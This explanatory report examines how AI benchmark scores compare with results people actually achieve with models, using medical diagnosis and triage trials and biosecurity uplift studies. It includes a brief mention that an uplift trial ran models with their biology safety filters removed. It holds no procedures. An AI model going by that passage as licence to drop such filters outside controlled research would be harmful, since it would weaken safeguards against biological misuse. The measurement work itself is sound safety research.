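# Measuring what an AI model delivers through its operator, compared with what benchmarks imply

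## What is the difference between what a benchmark implies and what an operator delivers?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run a model on every task and publish the share it gets right, which is the usual evidence of what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for the model of that name, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In a test like that, the model receives a problem and returns a solution to be marked, with nobody between the model and the result.

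Outside benchmarks, a person usually decides what to do with the model's output. A physician asks a chatbot about a patient and then judges the reply. A developer gives a coding program a task, reads the result and keeps some of it. The diagnosis or software therefore depends on both the model and the person, and it can be much worse than the model's score suggests, though it is occasionally better.

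The size of this difference matters to anyone who uses a benchmark score to predict something outside the benchmark, such as a hospital buying software or a government worried about misuse. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) judge that benchmarks alone predict downstream effects poorly, especially on tasks of economic or strategic importance. They say this is partly because multiple-choice tests often leave out how a system interacts with its users and surroundings.

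### Agents, harnesses and operators

A language model on its own produces one output for each input. To do anything longer than a single reply, it needs a harness, or scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model running in such a loop is called an agent. DeepLearning.AI's *Hermes vs. OpenClaw, Cybersecurity Alarms Ring, More-Interactive Conversations* describes the loop in one harness, Hermes Agent. The harness assembles a prompt from tool descriptions, stored memory, knowledge about the user and the conversation so far, has the model summarize older messages if the prompt is too long, and then sends the prompt to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool and repeats the cycle until the model produces a reply for the user.

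The same model can run in different harnesses. OpenAI has its own, Codex, and its launch page for Astra quotes a customer who was putting the model into another, Devin. So a benchmark score measures a model in a particular harness, with a particular prompt and budget. Elicitation is the general word for the prompting, tools and effort used to get a model's best performance. "Model alone" therefore means a model without an operator, but still with a harness and a prompt.

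The operator is the person or machine that directs a model, or carries out what it says, and so stands between its output and the final result. There are three usual arrangements:

- A person directs an agent. The developer with a coding agent is the standard case: the agent writes and runs the code, while the developer sets the aim and checks the work.
- A model advises a person who acts. This is the physician with a chatbot, or a novice at a laboratory bench following written instructions. The advice can be right at every point and the result still bad, because somebody else's hands do the work.
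- A model drives a machine. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot: 64.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 29.8% for Astra. A number like this already has the (simulated) machine in it, so it is closer to a result for the pair than most benchmark scores are.

### Three scores and what to subtract

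Suppose we give the same tasks, marked the same way, to the model without an operator, to the operator without the model, and to the two together. Call the model-alone score A, the operator-alone score H (for human, though the operator may be a machine), and the joint score J. These scores give three differences.

- Shortfall = A − J, the part of the model's own performance that does not reach the result.
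- Uplift = J − H, what access to the model adds to the operator.
- Synergy = J minus the larger of A and H, which is positive only if the pair beats both of its members.

Shortfall and uplift add up to A − H, so when the model is better than the operator, its lead is split between the two. Uplift can be large even when there is a shortfall. With invented scores of A = 90, H = 50 and J = 75, the pair scores 25 points above the operator alone, which is the uplift, but 15 points below the model alone, which makes the shortfall 15 and the synergy −15.

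The signs of these differences need more careful reading when the operator is stronger than the model. With A = 30, H = 80 and J = 75, the uplift is −5, meaning that a weak assistant has made an expert slightly worse, even though the shortfall of −45 looks very good in isolation. None of the three differences is enough by itself, and none means much if A and J come from different sets of tasks.

"Delivered capability" describes the result that operator and model produce together. "Benchmark-implied capability" describes the result one would expect in use if the benchmark score carried over unchanged. Neither is an established term. The established term in this area is "human uplift study", which Paskov and colleagues describe as the consensus label for experiments, usually randomized, that measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance. They also call the label a misnomer,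 since some of these studies find no increase.

They interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, 15 of which were randomized controlled trials, meaning that chance decided who got access to the model. Comparing the two groups in such a trial gives J and H but not A, so a plain two-group trial can show uplift but cannot show a shortfall. A benchmark gives only something like A.

### A worked example: physicians and GPT-4

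Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) obtained all three scores in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Their trial is still one of the clearest examples of the calculation, but it ran in November and December 2023 with GPT-4, a model several generations old, so its percentages don't show what current models can do in medicine.

Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the physicians could use ordinary resources such as Google or the clinical reference UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half also had ChatGPT Plus. For each case, the physician filled in a grid with three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two markers who did not know the physician's group scored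 each grid. The score measures reasoning across the whole grid, so 76% does not mean that 76% of the diagnoses were right.

To get the model-alone score, the researchers refined a prompt over several rounds, gave GPT-4 the cases in three separate sessions, and mixed its answers with the physicians' for blind grading.

The median score per case was 74% for physicians without the model (H), 76% for physicians with it (J) and 92% for the model alone (A). Uplift is 2 points, shortfall is 16 and synergy is −16. The uplift is about a ninth of the model's 18-point lead over physicians without it.

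These are differences between medians, however. Goh and colleagues' estimates come from a statistical model that accounts for the same physician answering several cases and for some cases being harder than others.

| Comparison | Difference of medians | Estimate by Goh and colleagues (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4 against without it (J − H, uplift) | 2 | 2 (−4 to 8) |
| GPT-4 alone against physicians without it (A − H) | 18 | 16 (2 to 30) |
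| GPT-4 alone against physicians with it (A − J, shortfall) | 16 | no figure given |

The published 16-point figure is the estimated difference between the model and physicians who did not have it. The 16-point shortfall compares the model with physicians who did have it, and it comes from subtracting one median from another, with no interval around it. Subtracting medians can give a different result from the estimated difference. Among senior (attending) physicians, the medians were 79% and 75%, four points apart, but the estimated difference was 0.5 points. Because A also rests on only three runs of the model, the shortfall is best read as large and probably in the teens.

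Researchers have reported this dataset in two ways. Goh and colleagues lead with the finding that access to the model did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning. *From Tool to Teammate*, a follow-up trial from 2025, starts from the finding that physicians with the model did worse than the model alone, and tests a version of GPT-4 customized for collaboration. "No uplift" and "a large shortfall" are both fair descriptions. A hospital considering handing out chatbot accounts without training wants to know the uplift, while someone who designs the software or trains the physicians wants to know the shortfall, because it is a rough measure of how much performance there is to recover.

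Each description is misleading on its own. "No uplift" suggests that GPT-4 was bad at these cases, which its 92% score contradicts. "A large shortfall" suggests that the physicians should have stepped aside, a conclusion Goh and colleagues explicitly warn against. Clinicians had selected and summarized the cases beforehand, so the model didn't have to interview a patient or work out which facts mattered. Experts had also refined its prompt over several rounds. A in this trial is therefore the score of a model that had a good deal of human help before it saw the cases, and a physician typing part of a case into a chat window may not have been using anything as capable.

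Even "no uplift" slightly overstates the result. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval of −4 to 8 rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that a null result of this kind does not show that the two groups were equivalent. It also notes that the trial did not measure why the model's advantage failed to carry over, so proposed explanations such as poor prompting remain hypotheses.

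Uplift also depends on the task. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a sister trial, gave 92 physicians cases that called for decisions about a patient's care, with no clear right answers. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. The model was the same and the participants came from the same specialties, so 2 points is not a fixed uplift for physicians using GPT-4.

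### A benchmark unlike the job, or an operator who loses what the model can do

When a model with excellent scores disappoints in use, there are two quite different things that may have happened. The benchmark may have been unlike the job, in which case the model would have disappointed with nobody in its way. Or the model could do the job perfectly well and the operator lost part of what it had to offer. If all the scores are on one scale, and A is the model-alone score on the job's own tasks, the whole gap splits like this:

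published score − J = (published score − A) + (A − J)

The bracket containing the published score depends on how realistic the benchmark's tasks are. The other bracket is the shortfall, or operator loss. Goh and colleagues gave the physicians and the model the same cases, so the 16-point gap they found is operator loss and can't be explained by an unrealistic benchmark.

The best-known illustration of task realism is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent gets the client's brief and input files and works alone. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's accepted work and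 decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives the newest scores as of July 2026: 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That is a steep rise in under a year, but the models may not account for all of it. The Center also moved to stronger harnesses and added a second agent that criticizes each draft until the work improves or the money runs out. It raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Even the best agent still falls short of the professional standard on roughly five projects in six.

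No operator caused that loss, because none was involved. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center, chose freelance work because it shows what agents can do on their own. The 15.8% is therefore an A, measured on tasks much closer to paid work than those in most benchmarks. J is unknown for the same projects. A freelancer working with Fable 5 could presumably deliver acceptable work nearly every time, since freelancers did so without it, and the benefit would then show up in hours saved and hardly at all in the pass rate. The index also leaves out projects that need direct contact with a client, where much of an operator's work would lie. It has not been validated by outside reviewers, and Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page gives the review verdict "Not enough info".

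*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) offers some reasons why ordinary benchmarks make these systems look so much better. Benchmark designers often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI systems instead of against people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

Some direct evidence supports the point about grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models. It reported a pass rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5, while human evaluators found 6.25%. In one deliverable, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed, but a grader would have to open the 3D file to notice.

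Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found the same pattern in its own work. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks of the kind they do themselves, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the verdict on automating the group's work as "not yet". Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

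More realistic tasks would shrink this part of the gap but would not change operator loss. Measuring operator loss requires keeping the tasks fixed and changing the operator, as Goh and colleagues did with physicians and an Oxford trial of medical advice later did with members of the public.

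## Why do people with a capable model do worse than the model alone?

The operators in the Oxford trial were members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two written scenarios from a set of ten. They asked participants to respond as though they were at home with the problem themselves. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed every medical condition they thought relevant to that choice.

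The trial randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups chatted with a model, one each for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before replying. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The operator-alone score H in this trial is therefore the score of a person with the internet, which is a fairly demanding comparison. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

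Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The marking was lenient because an answer counted as right if it included any condition from their combined list. A participant who wrote three guesses needed only one to match.

The researchers scored each model alone by giving it the full text of every scenario 60 times and asking the same two questions. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The average shortfall was therefore at least 60 percentage points on conditions and 12 on the course of action.

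People with a model did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action, but worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), a difference of roughly 13 percentage points. The abstract describes both results as "no better than the control group", which is true but understates how much worse people with a model did at naming conditions.

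People fell only slightly short of the models in choosing a course of action, partly because the models alone often chose wrongly. GPT-4o alone chose correctly in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, and people using Llama 3 did not do significantly worse than Llama 3 alone. The results for identifying conditions are more interesting, because the models alone were nearly perfect and most people using them still didn't get the right answer.

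Scores on an ordinary benchmark would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and the models mostly scored above the pass mark of about 60%. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions matching a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

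### Where the answer was lost

A participant could arrive at a relevant condition with the model's help or without it:

P(right) = P(model names it) × P(user adopts it, given that) + P(model does not name it) × P(user is right anyway)

Bean and colleagues measured the first probability by searching every conversation for the conditions that the model had mentioned. They give no figure for adoption, but their other numbers set an upper limit on it. If people were right only when the model had named a relevant condition, then all the correct answers, at most 34.5% of the total, came from the 65.7% of conversations in which GPT-4o named one, and adoption was at most 34.5 / 65.7, or 53%. The limit is lower if some people were also right in the conversations where GPT-4o named none. If one in five of those people were right, for example, it falls to 42%.

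| Model | Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Names one in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer includes one | Highest possible adoption rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% | 53% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% | 51% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% | 47% |

("Adoption" is a slightly loose word here. Some participants may have had the right condition in mind from the start, or listed a different relevant one. Strictly, the last column is the share who were right after the model had named something relevant.)

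No relevant condition appeared in roughly three out of ten conversations. In about half or more of the others, one appeared, but the participant's answer didn't include any.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Nine in 30 is close to the share of conversations in which no relevant condition came up, but 30 transcripts are too few to support much of a conclusion.

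The models also made mistakes of their own. In two conversations the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as more details came in. In two others it focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In the most alarming example, two people described the same bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency in the model, but it could equally well illustrate how much can depend on one missing detail. In either case, GPT-4o could have asked the first person how quickly the headache came on.

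Real users leave out information too, as paid participants acting out a script do. Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *What's Up, Doc?*, collected 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found users giving incomplete context and asking leading questions, which can push a model into agreeing with them. The conversations contain 25,000 user messages, a little over two each, which leaves the chatbot few chances to ask follow-up questions. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that seven of its 15 participants were unsure of their own health details or could not clearly recall them, especially the timing and frequency of symptoms. One told the chatbot to ask everything it needed to know. Such requests could produce an overwhelming list of questions, and another participant settled on asking for one question at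 a time.

The operator may not be responsible for this part of the loss. As Bean and colleagues say, doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a written-up case and the vague complaint that starts a real consultation. The 94.9% comes from cases that doctors had already written up. If the job is to get the facts from a worried person with no medical training, that figure doesn't show how well the models can do it, and some of the apparent operator loss is instead the other kind of gap, the difference between the test and the work. The trial can't separate the two, because it has no condition in which the model interviews somebody who knows what to mention.

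The same excuse doesn't apply to the second loss, because the right condition was already on the screen. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones. That seems a hard task for someone who only has the chat to go on, since each correct suggestion came with about two wrong ones.

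### Too little trust and too much

People can misjudge advice in two ways. Under-use, which the adoption term in the chain measures, is failing to act on correct advice. Over-reliance is acting on wrong advice. It lowers the last term, because someone who would have found the right answer without help accepts the model's wrong one instead.

The Oxford trial has evidence of both over-reliance and distrust, though the evidence for over-reliance is indirect. Participants who ignored the chatbot and searched the web as usual should have done about as well as the control group. People with a model did clearly worse, and in the follow-up survey they reported relying on search less than the control group did. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot took the place of a source that would have helped them more. Two participants explained their choices in ways that suggest misplaced trust, and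 one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant held back information to test the model's suggestions against it later, which is a sensible way to treat an unfamiliar adviser but is likely to make the advice worse.

Participants were mostly unaware that the model wasn't helping them. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

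Nobody in the trial was ill. Real patients can check where it hurts and have much more reason to try hard, but they may also be frightened or in pain. The scenarios also covered common conditions, for which web search works well, so the models might have compared better on a rare disease.

### When the operator is a clinician

Clinicians know which details matter and can judge a suggestion, so both losses should be smaller, and sometimes they are. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial on management decisions published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, physicians scored 35.7% without GPT-4 and 43.0% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Physicians using GPT-4 gained about seven of the eight points by which the model outscored unaided physicians, compared with 2 of 18 in the earlier diagnosis trial.

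The interval around the difference between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone runs from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points against them, so it doesn't rule out a moderate shortfall. The marking may also have helped the physicians. The rubric gave credit for good ideas and took nothing off for bad ones, so they could add the model's suggestions to an answer without giving up any of their own. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduces the estimated benefit of using GPT-4 from 6.5 points to 3.7 but doesn't eliminate it. These results don't establish a general rule about management and diagnosis, but advice that people can add to an answer does look easier to use than advice that requires them to change their minds.

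Medical students gained far more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which 77.5% of those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first, against 32.4% of those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The Oxford participants were assessing common complaints, for which a search engine could also help. The medical students faced harder diseases and probably had enough training to recognize a good answer.

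All of these trials used written cases. The best evidence from live care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with about three years of training. In 2024 Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records. In the first version, clinicians pressed a button to get feedback from a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit of 100 cases in which reviewers rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none unsafe. Yet clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the auditors noted many cases in which clinicians did not act on correct, practical feedback.

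Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, GPT-4o checks the record and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to open and acknowledge a red signal before going on. An early design ran the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

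Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, and the effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging its use. The independent review is important because several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

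*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The trial measured treatment failure within 14 days, including returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. The rate was 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect.

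This trial came close to measuring adoption directly. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Trained clinicians therefore under-used the advice on a large scale, even though they had to look at the alert before they could continue. However, "partly" may mean almost completely or hardly at all, so the true loss could be much smaller than the 80% of cases in which clinicians did not fully follow the advice.

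The trial provides much less evidence about over-reliance, because only 42 of the 1,000 alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, so clinicians had few chances to follow bad advice. Measuring over-reliance properly would require showing clinicians advice that the researchers know to be wrong, which is easier to justify with written cases than with patients.

Under-use probably isn't the main reason patients did no better. In the chain's terms, the chance of being right anyway was already very high, since 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure. Even perfect advice, fully followed, could have prevented failure in at most two patients in a hundred, and the researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Clinicians with AI did keep better records, and their odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71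 times as high for treatment plans. A model could improve a clinician's decisions even if most patients would have recovered regardless.

### Would newer models fix it?

The Oxford study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were old by the time the results came out, so it is reasonable to argue that a 2026 model would do better. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but they say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

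The older models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own, so more medical knowledge could not do much to help people identify conditions. Anyone who objects that newer models would do better must therefore mean that they ask better questions. Suppose GPT-4o's successor drew out every relevant fact, and so named a relevant condition in conversation as often as GPT-4o did when given the full text, 94.7% of the time. If participants then adopted it at 53%, the highest rate consistent with the trial, about 50% of them would finish with a right answer. The control group, who used a search engine, scored at most about 48%, calculated from the published odds ratio, so excellent questioning alone would only bring chatbot users roughly level with them.

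That calculation assumes people would adopt the model's suggestions at the same rate, which may be unfair. A model that has asked the right questions can offer one well-supported suggestion instead of the several doubtful ones GPT-4o offered, and people would presumably find that easier to act on. So the objection could still hold, but only if newer models both ask better questions and present their answers better.

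The evidence is mixed on whether models get the information they need from users. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), an evaluation of multi-turn consultations, 30% of failures came from leaving out the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. Another 40% came from hedging or giving generic advice about tests when the model already had enough information. Stronger models failed less often, but the proportions of each type of failure were much the same. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) found that models across families took incomplete histories, usually omitting past medical history.

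*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a blunter test that cut off the second half of the user's last message. A careful model should notice and ask about the missing text. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes answered confidently instead, and in one example Gemini recognized that the message was incomplete but still answered. Anthropic's Opus showed no substantive failure of this kind in a run of 50 items. These examples don't provide reliable failure rates, but they suggest that the behaviour varies between current models and that developers can train it.

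A model can recommend the wrong course of action even when no user is involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 960 responses to variations on 60 written cases, the product recommended too little urgency for 52% of the emergencies. Because the cases were written for the test, these errors can't be explained by patients leaving out information. Such advice could reach many people, since 32% of US adults in a poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026) said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

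Repeating the Oxford experiment with real people and 2026 models would settle the matter, but no such replication appears to have been published as of early October 2026. The closest study is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), which Google offered to 5,960 US adults who use the Google Health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal prompting against two versions of an agent that follows a structured procedure to prepare the user for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances, and users of the agents more often said they felt prepared. These results are encouraging for the idea that a better-designed conversation helps. But they measure only clinicians' ratings and users' feelings, and the Oxford participants who would happily have recommended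 GPT-4o are a reason to treat such measures with caution.

A larger trial has finished, but its results do not appear to have been published. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. Participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine, and the researchers also planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors, according to Veeva's trial listing. The models will be more than a year old when the results appear, but the trial should provide all three scores on a sample about five times the size of Oxford's.

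## Does help with single steps add up to a finished physical result?

Participants in the medical trials only had to write down an answer. In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice by hand, often over several days. A mistake at one stage can ruin everything after it, so a person could get useful help from a model at nearly every stage and still not produce a finished result.

The researcher Luca Righetti recalls in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such a model to do the work, so Righetti helped run a trial to find out.

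### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly science undergraduates. It randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions.

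Both groups worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Scientists measured each sample against a numerical criterion without knowing which group it came from.

Three of the trial's five tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) formed a core sequence representing the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants used a harmless virus, and the researchers kept the tasks separate, so no one used what they had made in one task as material for the next. Even the trial's end-to-end endpoint therefore required only that the same person succeed at all three core tasks, which is easier than completing a single continuous project.

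Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with models and five without completed all three.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Cell culture (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Virus production (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
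| RNA measurement (extension) | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

(The counts for single tasks are calculated from the published rates.)

The measured uplift is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. If the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about three times in four (P = 0.759).

A benefit is most likely in cell culture (P = 0.059). Participants with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But these P values are fairly weak evidence, because the researchers tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests and used one-sided tests, which can only detect a benefit.

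Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, running from starting a task to completing it. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was the final step of cloning. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 out of 17, which would fit a count of the core tasks alone.)

The 21 leads are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from four sets of overlapping results. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the four before it, so a group in which more people start will tend to stay ahead at later steps, and more people with models did start. For each task, Hong and colleagues estimate a probability of between 81% and 96% that access to models helped people get further.

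The results also depend on how the researchers defined success. Each task had an intermediate milestone, and in virus production ten people in each group reached it. The full criterion was met by 14 people with models and nine without. More people with models met the full criterion than reached the milestone meant to precede it, probably because the researchers had lowered the full criterion to a fifth of its original level. They did so after the laboratory work but before they knew who was in which group, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original target. The correction was sensible, but the six-point lead in virus production appears only on the full criterion, not on the milestone.

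### What people expected

A language model can't physically do lab work, so this trial has no model-alone score and no shortfall in the strict sense. Forecasts made before the results came out are the nearest thing to a benchmark-implied result. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core sequence.

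The superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, so their expertise did not help them predict how well beginners would do.

The 95% interval for four successes out of 77 is about 2% to 13%. The forecast of 27% for people with models is far outside that range, and even the superforecasters' 16% looks too high. The 12% forecast for the internet group is consistent with what happened, so most of the forecasting error came from overestimating how well people with models would do.

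### The same generation of models on a screen

Mid-2025 models could greatly help beginners answer biology questions on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that used problems from eight benchmarks, some taking up to 13 hours. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with models or with the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in the laboratory trial.

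Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with models as without. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the benchmark on which o3 had outscored the experts, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Experts without models scored 22.2%, although they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On one coding task, novices went from 16.7% to 77.8%.

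The exception was a long virology task for which every participant received the key research paper. The internet group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models had less to add because participants could read the paper instead of searching for the information. Uplift is measured against what the operator already has, and here the paper provided most of what participants needed.

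The study also has model-alone scores, so its shortfall can be calculated for several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Novices with models (J) | Models alone (A) | Shortfall (A − J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% | 23.9 points |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% | 18.3 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | −0.2 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −6.7 points |

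On the first two benchmarks, novices had a model that could answer about half or more of the questions correctly on its own, but they scored much lower. The true shortfall may be larger, because the models alone answered from a single prompt, while the participants had the web, several models and plenty of time. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, but beginners are poorly equipped to do that, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

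On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the pair beat the best model. This result is less certain than it looks because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the benchmark early.

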